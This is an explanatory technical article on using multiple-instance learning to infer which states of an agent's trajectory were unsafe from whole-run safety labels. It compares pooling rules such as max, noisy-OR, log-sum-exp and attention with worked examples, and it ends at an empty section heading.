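# Inferring which states were unsafe from labels on whole trajectories: multiple-instance learning and its pooling rules

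## Why a label on a whole trajectory leaves the cost of each state unknown

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning for data in which each label applies to a group of examples rather than to a single example. For instance, a hospital may know which patients have a disease without knowing which patch of each scan shows it. Similarly, a person who watches a robot or a software agent may label the whole run safe or unsafe, but the algorithms that train an agent to avoid danger usually need a number for every moment of the run. Multiple-instance learning offers a way to estimate those numbers from the labels. It requires a pooling rule, a function that combines estimates about single moments into one prediction about the whole run.

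### States, policies and costs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory of $T$ steps. Danger often depends on the action as well as the situation. For example, driving forward at the top of a staircase is dangerous, but waiting there is harmless. From here on, "state" therefore means a state-action pair, which is the agent's situation at one time step together with its action at that step.

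An agent that maximises reward alone will take whatever risks pay. A designer can subtract something from the reward for each unsafe act, but must then decide how many saved seconds a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two quantities apart, and Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, note that designers often favour a separate cost function over the arduous work of rewriting the reward. Each state has a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the learner looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

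$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The limit $d$ is fixed in advance, and the expectation is over the trajectories the policy produces. Many papers also discount the terms for later steps, which doesn't affect the argument here. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

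*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem in a common way, by including the constraint in the objective. The learner maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times expected cost, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy is over the cost limit and lowers it when the policy is under. The designer no longer has to guess how to weigh collisions against seconds, but the algorithm still needs a cost for every state.

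The constraint bounds an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A policy within its limit may therefore occasionally pass through unsafe states, so "safe" means something different for a policy than for a state.

### One mark for a whole run

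In a simulator, a line of code computes the cost of each state. Outside a simulator, somebody has to write the cost function or label each state by hand. Chirra and colleagues observe that the function for a self-driving car would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other unsafe manoeuvre, and account for all the vehicles and pedestrians nearby. Labelling by hand avoids the programming but takes much more work, because a ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 states. Gelo and colleagues call cost annotation at every step prohibitively expensive in practice.

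Labelling a whole drive takes far less work than labelling each state in it, and sometimes the label already exists. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives vehicle accidents and toxic chatbot replies reported by users as examples of bad trajectories that accumulate without a labelling campaign.

An unsafe label on a whole trajectory can leave open which states were unsafe. In a five-step run, a delivery robot leaves the depot, crosses the lobby, turns into a corridor and clips a person, halts for a moment, and hands over the parcel. The true costs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A supervisor who calls a run unsafe whenever any state in it was unsafe marks this one unsafe. Five states that can each be safe or unsafe allow $2^5 = 32$ patterns of cost, and the label rules out only the pattern with no unsafe state, leaving 31. A safe label would have settled the cost of every state, because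 only that pattern would remain. A safe label is therefore as informative as separate labels on all $T$ states of a trajectory, while an unsafe label on a long trajectory carries almost no information about any particular state.

Guessing which steps were unsafe does not help much. A learner that marks all five steps as unsafe penalises leaving the depot, which the robot must do on every run, and one that marks only the last step penalises delivering parcels.

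Finer feedback narrows the possibilities but takes more effort to collect. Chirra and colleagues show an evaluator the entire trajectory, then cut it into contiguous segments that each receive a label. Cutting the robot's run after step two would give one safe segment and one unsafe one, which would reduce the possible patterns from 31 to 7 but require two labels instead of one. Gelo and colleagues work with stop-feedback, in which a supervisor or an automatic monitor halts the run at its first unsafe step. This gives the time of the collision, which a label on the whole trajectory does not, but it gives no direct information about which earlier actions caused it. The robot may already have been going too fast when it crossed the lobby at step two.

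A learner can sometimes stay within a cost budget without knowing the cost of each state. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) train a scoring network on comparisons between short clips and use it to rank whole trajectories. They calibrate the cut-off with 200 yes-or-no judgements of whether a run exceeded its budget, then train a policy to imitate the trajectories that pass. The resulting policies stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen simulated tasks. When Haroon and Fleming instead weighted individual recorded steps in the imitation, the policies often broke the budget, even with weights computed from the true cost. Correct per-state costs therefore don't make every algorithm safe. But imitation is limited to recorded behaviour, and a constrained learner that tries new behaviour has to estimate the cost of each step as it goes.

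### Bags, instances and the any-unsafe-state rule

The multiple-instance problem, in which one label covers many candidates, got its name from drug research. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduces it with a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a key chain that holds one working key but doesn't say which key it is, and the locksmith cannot try the door. The locksmith can look for a shape that appears on every chain. Chains from people in other businesses also help, because none of their keys opens the room.

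A molecule can twist into many shapes, called conformations, and it acts as a drug if at least one of them fits a binding site on a larger molecule. The laboratory observes only whether the molecule as a whole is active. Dietterich and colleagues studied whether molecules smell of musk, using only compounds on which all the published judgements by human experts agreed. One data set had 92 molecules with 476 conformations, and the other had 102 molecules with 6,598 conformations, or about 65 for each label. Algorithms that treated every conformation of a musk molecule as a positive example did very poorly. An algorithm that tried to identify the responsible conformations correctly predicted the labels of 89% of the molecules.

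In the vocabulary that has since become standard, the labelled set is a bag and its unlabelled members are instances. Each instance has a hidden label $y_t$, either 0 or 1, and the bag's label $Y$ is 1 if and only if at least one instance has the label 1. Since the largest of several zeros and ones is 1 exactly when a 1 is among them, the rule has a compact form:

$$Y = \max_t \, y_t .$$

Applied to trajectories, this is the any-unsafe-state rule. For the robot, $\max(0,0,1,0,0) = 1$.

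| Multiple-instance learning | Musk data | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| bag | molecule | trajectory |
| instance | conformation | state |
| hidden instance label $y_t$ | whether this shape produces the smell | whether this state is unsafe |
| bag label $Y$ | musk or not | unsafe or safe |

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drew this correspondence between trajectories and bags, though for numerical ratings of a run and not for safety marks. (Usage varies. In SafeMIL a bag is a set of several trajectories.)

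According to *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), the original formulation of multiple-instance learning assumes that the instances in a bag are statistically independent and that their order is irrelevant. Neither assumption holds for a robot, whose position at step four depends on what it did at step three. Early and colleagues therefore gave their models a memory, so that the value of a step could depend on what came before.

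The any-unsafe-state rule, under which a single unsafe state makes the whole trajectory unsafe, may also be wrong for a given supervisor. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a traffic jam, where each car in a photograph is a positive instance but one car does not make a jam. Similarly, a supervisor may forgive brief lapses, and a program with a budget rule calls a trajectory unsafe only when its total cost exceeds a limit. Chirra and colleagues tell their evaluators to follow the any-unsafe-state rule because, they argue, counting unsafe states or judging by feel makes human feedback less consistent. Whether people follow the rule without being told to is an empirical question.

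### From state scores to a predicted label

Most current methods fit the hidden labels with the same recipe. A neural network takes in one state and puts out a state score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the state is unsafe. The same network, with the same weights, scores every state of every trajectory. A pooling rule then combines the scores of one trajectory into a single probability $P$ that the trajectory's label is "unsafe". *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes it as common practice to choose a rule whose result does not depend on the order of the instances. Finally, the cross-entropy loss compares $P$ with the label that the supervisor gave:

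$$L = -\big[\,Y \log P + (1-Y)\log(1-P)\,\big].$$

The loss is small when $P$ is close to the trajectory's label and grows without bound as $P$ approaches the wrong label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all labelled trajectories. The state labels $y_t$ do not appear in this loss.

Suppose the network gives the robot's five steps the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, and the pooling rule takes the largest. Then $P = 0.70$, and with the label "unsafe" the loss is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$. If the supervisor had marked the run safe, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$, and training would have lowered the score of step three. If the scores of steps three and four are swapped, the highest score falls on the halt instead of the collision, but $P$ is still 0.70 and the loss with the label "unsafe" is still 0.36. The loss on this one trajectory therefore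 doesn't favor the correct scores over the swapped ones.

Other trajectories can correct a model that mistakes halting for the unsafe state. If the robot also halts on many runs that the supervisor marked safe, a high score for halting produces a large loss on each of those runs, so the model has to give the high score to another state. If the robot halts only after collisions, halting never appears in a safe run, and the safe runs add no loss that would correct the mistake.

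After training, the pooling rule is no longer needed, and the constrained learner uses the state scores as costs. Chirra and colleagues round these scores, giving a state a cost of 1 if its estimated probability of being safe is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

### Predicting the label and finding the unsafe state

The recipe can be used to predict the label of a new trajectory, which is enough for sorting recorded runs, or to find the unsafe states, which a per-state cost requires. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) calls predicting bag labels the main goal of multiple-instance learning and finding the positive instances the more challenging one. Research has mixed the two aims from the start. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, remarks that Dietterich and colleagues set out to learn a classifier for single instances but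 measured its success on whole bags. A plausible reason is that nobody knew which of a molecule's conformations were responsible for its smell.

A model can predict the label of every trajectory correctly without identifying which states were unsafe. If a robot halts after every collision and at no other time, a model that gives a high score only to halting labels every run correctly but never identifies the collision. A constrained learner that used these scores as costs would train the robot not to stop after hitting someone.

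Errors on individual states also affect state-level and trajectory-level accuracy differently. On a safe trajectory, wrongly flagging a single state as unsafe makes the predicted trajectory label wrong. Carbonneau and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that mislabels only 1% of the instances in each negative bag and therefore mislabels every negative bag. On an unsafe trajectory, once the classifier flags one state, the scores of the other states don't affect the predicted label.

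As a result, the better model at one level can be the worse one at the other. Vanwinckelen gives an example in which one instance in seven is positive. In terms of safety, an alarm-prone classifier recognises 90% of unsafe states but only 20% of safe ones, while a quiet classifier recognises 20% of unsafe states and 70% of safe ones. The quiet classifier classifies about 63% of all states correctly, and the alarm-prone one about 30%. Which classifier is more accurate on trajectories depends on how the same states are grouped. If safe trajectories have five steps and unsafe ones have two, the alarm-prone classifier labels about 50% of trajectories correctly and the quiet one 30%. If safe trajectories have one step and unsafe ones have six, the quiet classifier labels 78% correctly and the alarm-prone one 60%.

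Vanwinckelen also shows that a model that labels every possible bag correctly must label every instance correctly, because a bag may contain just one instance. But in practice, trajectories rarely have only one step, and models make mistakes.

A model can predict the labels of bags well and still do little better than chance on the instances inside them. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon tested six neural networks on synthetic bags and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. TransMIL scored 0.96 for bags but 0.54 for instances. The gap is not inevitable, since another network, Conjunctive MIL, scored about 0.95 on both.

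The closest evidence for agents comes from Haroon and Fleming, whose clip comparisons constrain only the sum of values over each clip. A network can therefore shift value from one step to another without changing the loss, as long as the sums stay the same. The trained networks ranked whole trajectories reliably on every task, but their agreement on which steps belonged in the top one percent varied widely, with overlaps from 0.39 to 0.92. Networks trained with supervision at every step disagreed about as much, so coarse labels cannot be the only cause.

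For a constrained learner, mistakes about single states add up. A cost model that wrongly flags 1% of safe states assigns a cost of 10 to a run of 1,000 safe steps. The limit in Haroon and Fleming's navigation tasks is 25, so this error would leave 15 for real violations and make the agent more cautious than necessary. Unsafe states that the model misses add no cost, so the agent can enter them as often as doing so increases its reward.

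Measuring such mistakes requires the state labels that are missing. Carbonneau and colleagues name the scarcity of benchmark data sets with known instance labels as one of the challenges in developing algorithms that classify single instances. Research on agents can avoid this problem because a simulator has the true cost of every state. Researchers can compute a scripted label for each trajectory from those costs in place of a human rater's label, hide the costs during training, and then use them to check the scores.

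## Max, noisy-OR, log-sum-exp and attention as models of how a label arises

The pooling rule determines which states a trajectory label can affect, and by how much. It also reflects an assumption about how the labeller judges a run. A supervisor who reacts only to the worst moment will accept some runs that a supervisor whose concern builds with each risky step would mark unsafe. A rule that fits one supervisor can identify the wrong states as unsafe when applied to the other's labels.

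Suppose the network now gives the delivery robot's five steps the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The collision is at step three and the halt at step four.

### How a label moves the score of a state

A network usually computes a state score in two stages. It first produces a number $z_t$ of any size, the logit, and then turns the logit into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

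$$p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}} .$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the gradient. For an unsafe trajectory the loss is $-\log P$, and the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t}\cdot p_t(1-p_t).$$

This quantity is the push on state $t$, which raises the state's score if positive and lowers it if negative. For a safe trajectory, $-1/(1-P)$ replaces $1/P$. Because one network scores every state, a push on one state also changes the scores of similar states.

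Elementary probability limits what $P$ can be. Suppose the scores really are the probabilities that the states are unsafe, and the supervisor follows the any-unsafe-state rule. The trajectory is unsafe whenever its riskiest state is, so $P$ cannot be lower than the largest score. It also cannot exceed the sum of the scores:

$$\max_t p_t \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_t p_t\Big).$$

For the robot, the probability $P$ that at least one state was unsafe must lie between 0.60 and 0.90. It is 0.60 if the other steps are unsafe only when step three is, and 0.90 if no two steps are ever unsafe in the same run. Several popular rules give less than 0.60, so they do not compute this probability, though they may still be useful in training.

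### Max

The simplest rule takes the largest score:

$$P = \max_t p_t .$$

The max rule fits a supervisor who judges a run by its worst moment. Ten acts that each score 0.10 give $P = 0.10$, the same as one such act. For the robot, $P = 0.60$.

The derivative $\partial P/\partial p_t$ is 1 for the top-scoring state and 0 for every other state. An unsafe label therefore gives the collision a push of $1 - 0.60 = 0.40$, while a safe label would give it a push of $-0.60$. The other four steps get no push from either label. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, note as an advantage of this rule that its predictions for states and trajectories cannot contradict each other when both use the same threshold.

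The main problem with max pooling is that the gradient from each trajectory passes through only its highest-scoring state. If the robot hits two people in one run, the lower-scoring collision contributes no gradient. This problem is worst at the start of training. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, point out that the initial scores are essentially random, so each update depends on a randomly selected instance. They describe max pooling as sensitive to initialisation and generally unstable.

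How much this matters depends on the network. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) observe in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* that a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, can spread the error signal to neighbouring steps even when the signal enters at only one.

But memory can make it harder to locate the unsafe step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Each instance was the solution up to a given step. With max pooling, the average score on wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. The model's ability to locate the first error improved early in training and then collapsed. The last instance contains all the earlier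 steps, so a high score there is enough to predict the label. A model that scores a robot's steps with a memory of the whole run could likewise score only the last step, the delivery of the parcel, as unsafe.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR treats every state as an independent chance of making the trajectory unsafe. The trajectory is safe only if all the states are safe, which has probability $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, so

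$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1-p_t).$$

For the robot, the product is $0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.292$ and $P \approx 0.708$.

Maron and Lozano-Perez introduced the noisy-OR rule to multiple-instance learning in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*. They looked for a point in feature space near at least one instance of every positive bag and far from all instances of the negative bags. An instance at distance $d$ from a candidate point matches it with probability $e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.78 at distance 0.5 and 0.02 at distance 2. A positive bag contributes $1-\prod(1-e^{-d^2})$, the probability that at least one of its instances matches, and a negative bag contributes $\prod(1-e^{-d^2})$, the probability that none does. They called the product of these terms over all bags diverse density, and searched for the point where it is highest.

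In one test, each bag held 50 points scattered at random over a square of side 100, and a bag was positive if any of its points fell in a central square of side 5. With five positive and five negative bags, an ordinary density estimate showed no clear peak, but diverse density had its maximum inside the central square. A neural network applies the same formula with its state scores in place of $e^{-d^2}$.

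The noisy-OR formula can describe a supervisor in two ways. The supervisor may follow the any-unsafe-state rule exactly, in which case $p_t$ is the model's probability that state $t$ is unsafe. Or the supervisor may be unreliable, and $p_t$ is the chance that state $t$ prompts them to label the trajectory unsafe. Either way, repeated low-scoring states raise the probability of an unsafe label. Ten states with a score of 0.10 give $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, where max gives 0.10.

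Every state receives a push. Differentiating the product leaves out one factor:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t} = \prod_{s \ne t}(1-p_s) = \frac{1-P}{1-p_t}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the push cancels the factor $1-p_t$. The gradient of the loss on an unsafe trajectory is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -\,p_t\,\frac{1-P}{P}, \qquad\text{so the push is}\qquad \frac{p_t}{P} - p_t .$$

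An unsafe state makes the whole trajectory unsafe, so by Bayes' rule $p_t/P$ is the probability that state $t$ was unsafe, given the unsafe label. The push is this posterior probability minus the current score $p_t$. It is $0.848 - 0.60 = 0.248$ for the collision, about 0.041 for the steps with a score of 0.10, and about 0.021 for those with a score of 0.05. Unlike max, noisy-OR also slightly raises the scores of the harmless steps, and training on safe trajectories has to lower them again.

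On a safe trajectory the posterior is zero for every state, so the push is $0 - p_t$. In *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, Viola, Platt and Zhang derive both cases from one expression, a bag weight $(Y-P)/P$ times an instance weight $p_t$. They note that each instance in a negative bag gets the same weight as it would in ordinary training, where it has its own label. This is correct because a safe label means that every state in the trajectory was safe.

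### Why noisy-OR struggles with long trajectories

Suppose a trajectory has 100 states, each with a score of 0.5 at the start of training. Then $1-P = 2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The model already predicts "unsafe" with near certainty, so an unsafe label gives each state a push of only about $4 \times 10^{-31}$, while a safe label gives each a push of −0.5. At this stage, unsafe trajectories therefore barely change the network, and safe ones drive all the scores down.

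The stall does not have to last. If half the trajectories are unsafe and the network gives every state the same score, the gradients from the safe and unsafe labels cancel when $P = 0.5$. With 100 states, this corresponds to a score of about 0.007 per state. Initializing the logits near −5 instead of 0 starts the scores near this value, though the right initial logit depends on the trajectory's length.

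*Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) also lists numerical underflow, from multiplying many small numbers, as a practical issue with noisy-OR. In single precision, the product of 150 probabilities of 0.5 rounds to zero. Summing logarithms avoids the underflow but does not fix the vanishing gradient. Chirra and colleagues report that the same product of safe probabilities goes to zero on long segments and makes the gradients unstable, so they train on a surrogate loss.

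Low scores also cause trouble, because noisy-OR can combine many of them into a high probability. For a trajectory of 500 states, each with a score of 0.01, max gives $P = 0.01$ and noisy-OR gives $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$. A noisy-OR model can therefore predict an unsafe label correctly without giving any state a high score.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a speech recogniser on labels that listed only which speech sounds occurred in an utterance. The noisy-OR model gave one sound a probability of about 0.02 throughout an utterance of 130 time frames. Wang and colleagues calculate that these scores combine to about 0.93, so training did little to raise the scores of the frames in which the sound occurred. By the formula above, each frame would have received a push of only 0.0016.

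They also found noisy-OR too harsh on false alarms. In one utterance, the max model wrongly detected a sound with a probability above 0.999 for seven frames in a row. The loss for this mistake is about 15.5 under max. It would be at least 48 under noisy-OR, which treats the seven frames as separate events. The same problem arises when a robot leans over a ledge for seven consecutive steps, because noisy-OR counts each step separately even though the supervisor sees a single dangerous act.

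$P$ should grow with length if the states are independent. If each of 500 states had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 99.3% of such trajectories would contain an unsafe state. The error comes from treating neighbouring steps as independent, and from network scores on harmless states that are rarely low enough for such a long product.

### Log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp replaces the maximum with a smooth function. *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks* (2014) uses it to pool scores for points in an image into a score for the whole image. For a trajectory, the formula is

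$$P = \frac{1}{r}\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{r p_t}\Big).$$

The exponential makes high scores count for more, and the sharpness $r$ controls how much more. As $r$ goes to zero, $P$ approaches the mean of the scores, and as $r$ grows, it approaches the maximum. The robot's scores have a mean of 0.18, and log-sum-exp gives 0.205 at $r=1$, 0.329 at $r=5$ and 0.520 at $r=20$.

The mean suits a labeller who judges a run by how much of it was unsafe, so it fits the any-unsafe-state rule poorly. A related rule, noisy-AND, predicts a positive label once the mean passes a learned threshold. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) introduced it to model experts who label an image of cells by the condition that affects most of the cells. With a threshold of one half and a fairly steep slope (10 in the paper's formula), noisy-AND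 gives the robot's run a 0.033 probability of a positive label.

Log-sum-exp lies between these labellers and one who judges by the worst moment, but its formula doesn't follow from any simple account of how a labeller decides. At $r=5$, its prediction for the robot is well below 0.60, so it cannot be the probability that at least one state was unsafe. Even if the network scores the collision 1 and every other step 0, log-sum-exp predicts 0.683, while max and noisy-OR predict 1. Log-sum-exp reaches 1 only if every score is 1, so training on an unsafe label also pushes the safe steps' scores up somewhat.

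The derivative is a set of weights that sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t} = w_t = \frac{e^{r p_t}}{\sum_s e^{r p_s}} .$$

At $r=5$ the collision has a weight of 0.774, and an unsafe label gives it a push of 0.564. The other steps get pushes between 0.007 and 0.017. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, count spreading the gradient across inputs as an advantage over max. If two inputs are nearly tied for the highest value, they receive similar gradients, which don't jump when the inputs change places.

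The main failure is dilution, because the factor $1/T$ can pull $P$ below the maximum by as much as $\log(T)/r$. If one state scores 1 and the other 499 score 0, then $P = 0.052$ at $r = 5$. Raising $P$ to 0.9 would require a sharpness $r$ of about 62, where nearly all the gradient goes to the highest-scoring state, as it does under max.

Leaving out the factor $1/T$ avoids dilution, but the result can then exceed 1 and so fail to be a probability. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives bounds for this version, which lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\log(T)/r$. With 500 scores of 0 and $r=5$, the result is 1.24.

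The problem disappears if log-sum-exp combines logits instead of scores:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{r}\log\sum_{t} e^{r z_t}\Big).$$

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, use this version with $r=6$ to learn when a robot arm should ask for help. They label each episode only as a success or a failure. They explicitly assume that the robot never needed help in a successful episode and should have asked at least once in a failed one. An arm that fumbles an object and recovers would violate the first part of this assumption.

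At $r=1$ this version becomes $P = S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the odds $p_t/(1-p_t)$, because the exponential of a logit is the odds. This is the probability that noisy-OR would give if one already knew that at most one state was unsafe. For the robot it is 0.646, a little below noisy-OR. At $r=6$ the result is 0.600, practically the maximum. Raising $r$ also reduces the effect of length. With 500 states at 0.01, the result is 0.835 at $r=1$ but only 0.028 at $r=6$.

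Viola and colleagues trace the version with $r=1$ to a 1990 system for reading handwritten digits in ZIP codes, and describe how it makes the states compete. The total push on a trajectory is $Y-P$, and each state gets a share in proportion to its odds. This competition helps single out one state in an unsafe trajectory, but it is unsuitable for a safe one, where every score should fall. With 500 states at 0.5, a safe label gives each state a push of only −0.002, compared with −0.5 under noisy-OR.

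### The softmax-weighted average

The weights $w_t$ also appear in another rule, the softmax-weighted average:

$$P = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{r p_t}}{\sum_s e^{r p_s}} .$$

The softmax-weighted average runs from the mean to the maximum as $r$ grows, just as log-sum-exp does, and people often confuse the two. The terminology adds to the confusion, because *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls log-sum-exp "softmax", while most of the machine-learning literature uses that name for the weights. *Comparison of Methods Generalizing Max- and Average-Pooling* (2021) points out that the weights approximate the position of the maximum and that the weighted average approximates its value. At the same sharpness of $r=5$, the softmax-weighted average predicts 0.482 for the robot's run, while log-sum-exp predicts 0.329.

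The weighted average models a labeller who attends mostly, but not entirely, to the worst moments. It comes closer than log-sum-exp to the any-unsafe-state rule, predicting 0.974 for perfect scores at $r=5$, but it still departs from that rule in long trajectories. McFee and colleagues prove that no instance in a bag of $T$ can have a weight above $e^r/(e^r + T - 1)$. With 500 states, this bound is 0.5% at $r=1$, where the average hardly differs from a plain mean. It rises to 23% at $r=5$ and 90% at about $r=8.4$. McFee and colleagues let the network learn $r$ along with its other parameters.

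The gradient has an extra term, because raising a score also raises its weight:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t} = w_t\,\big(1 + r\,(p_t - P)\big).$$

This is negative for any state whose score is more than $1/r$ below $P$. At $r=5$ the threshold for the robot is $0.482 - 0.2 = 0.282$, so an unsafe label raises the collision's score, with a push of 0.613, and slightly lowers the other four. That is the right outcome if the network already scores the unsafe state highest, but if it wrongly scores the halt highest, the same term lowers the collision's score.

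Jia and colleagues identify this self-reinforcement as a risk, especially at high sharpness, and remove it by treating the weights as constants when they compute the gradient. The push then becomes $w_t\,p_t(1-p_t)/P$, which is never negative on an unsafe trajectory. The change raised the model's average F1 score, which combines its accuracy on wrong and on correct solutions, from 62.5 to 64.3 on a benchmark where people had marked the first error in mathematical solutions.

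Wang and colleagues recommend a variant that weights each score by itself, which they call linear softmax:

$$P = \frac{\sum_t p_t^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t} = \frac{2p_t - P}{\sum_s p_s}.$$

For the robot, it gives 0.428. An unsafe label raises scores above $P/2$ and lowers those below it, which drives the scores towards 0 and 1. A safe label pushes all the scores towards $P/2$, so those below it rise at first. Wang and colleagues argue that this does no lasting harm, because $P$ keeps shrinking and all the scores end up at zero.

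### Attention

In every rule so far, a formula fixes how much each score counts. Attention lets the network learn it. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, describe each instance by a list of numbers $\mathbf h_t$, its features, and average the features instead of the scores:

$$\mathbf z = \sum_t a_t \mathbf h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf w^\top \tanh(\mathbf V \mathbf h_t)\}}{\sum_s \exp\{\mathbf w^\top \tanh(\mathbf V \mathbf h_s)\}}, \qquad P = g(\mathbf z).$$

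Training fits the vector $\mathbf w$, the matrix $\mathbf V$ and the classifier $g$. *CAR-MIL* (2026) still presents weights of this general form as standard attention-based multiple-instance learning. The model assumes very little about the labeller, only that some weighted summary of the trajectory predicts the label. It does not require the summary to follow the rule that a trajectory is unsafe if any of its states is unsafe.

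The gradient is easiest to follow when $g$ is a logistic function of $\mathbf v^\top \mathbf z$ plus a constant. The evidence of danger in state $t$ is then $e_t = \mathbf v^\top \mathbf h_t$, and $\bar e$ is its attention-weighted average. Training changes $e_t$ in proportion to $(Y-P)\,a_t$ and the quantity inside the exponential in proportion to $(Y-P)\,a_t\,(e_t - \bar e)$. Attention therefore shifts towards states with above-average evidence of danger on an unsafe trajectory, and away from them on a safe one. Both changes are close to zero for a state with almost no attention.

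Suppose the trained network gives the robot's steps the weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.75 and 0.05. The largest weight is on the halt, a safe step. The predicted label can still be correct if the robot halts only after collisions, as in the earlier example. In a network with a memory, the features of the halt may also contain information about the collision.

An attention weight therefore measures how much a state contributes to the summary, not the probability that the state is dangerous. A state can contribute because it looks safe. The weights also add up to one in every trajectory, so the total is the same for a safe run as for a disastrous one, and ten equally dangerous collisions in one run can each get a weight of at most a tenth. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that the attention network does not provide scores as an instance classifier does, and they call its weights a proxy for those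 scores.

Applying $g$ to a single state's features doesn't solve the problem. McFee and colleagues explain that because $g$ is usually nonlinear, its output for the average has no direct relationship to its outputs for the individual instances.

The proxy is often useful. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) notes that diseased regions typically receive high attention, but it also shows attention methods giving high values to healthy regions.

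Attention can also violate the any-unsafe-state rule in a way that max and noisy-OR cannot. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) proposes a test for this, in which the training data contain a "poison" class of items that occurs only in negative bags. A model can tell the training bags apart by detecting either the positive items or the absence of poison, but the multiple-instance assumption requires it to use the positive items. For an agent, the poison might be a green light that happens to come on only in safe training runs. Attention over features could then classify a run with both a collision and a green light as safe, because the light can offset the evidence of the collision. Max and noisy-OR avoid this because a low score for the light cannot cancel a high score for the collision.

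A variant keeps a score for each state and uses the learned weights only to average the scores, so that $P = \sum_t a_t p_t$. With the weights above, however, $P$ is only 0.145 for the robot, because three quarters of the weight falls on a score of 0.10. Wang and colleagues show that the model can reduce its loss on a safe trajectory (a negative bag) by moving weight away from the high scores, without lowering them. This is possible because the derivative of $P$ with respect to a score is $a_t$, while its derivative with respect to an unnormalised weight is proportional to $p_t - P$.

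If the supervisor had marked the run safe, these weights would give a loss of 0.16, even though step three scores 0.60. Max would give a loss of 0.92 and push that score down. With the weights, the false alarm remains after training, and the constrained learner receives it as a cost.

### The rules side by side

The predictions below are for the robot's original scores, for perfect scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and for 500 states with a score of 0.01 each.

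| Pooling rule | Labeller it describes | Robot's scores | Perfect scores | 500 states at 0.01 | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | goes by the worst state | 0.600 | 1 | 0.01 | only the top state learns |
| Noisy-OR | may react to each state independently | 0.708 | 1 | 0.993 | saturates in long trajectories |
| Log-sum-exp of scores, $r=5$ | between the average and the worst state | 0.329 | 0.683 | 0.01 | dilutes a brief danger |
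| Log-sum-exp of logits, $r=6$ | close to the worst state | 0.600 | 1 | 0.028 | few states learn at high $r$ |
| Softmax-weighted average, $r=5$ | mostly the worst states | 0.482 | 0.974 | 0.01 | reinforces early guesses |
| Mean | goes by the average | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.01 | an unsafe label raises safe states too |
| Attention over scores, weights as above | depends on the learned weights | 0.145 | 0.100 | 0.01 | weight can avoid high scores |
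| Attention over features | any weighted summary | no scores | no scores | no scores | weights are not probabilities |

### From scores to costs

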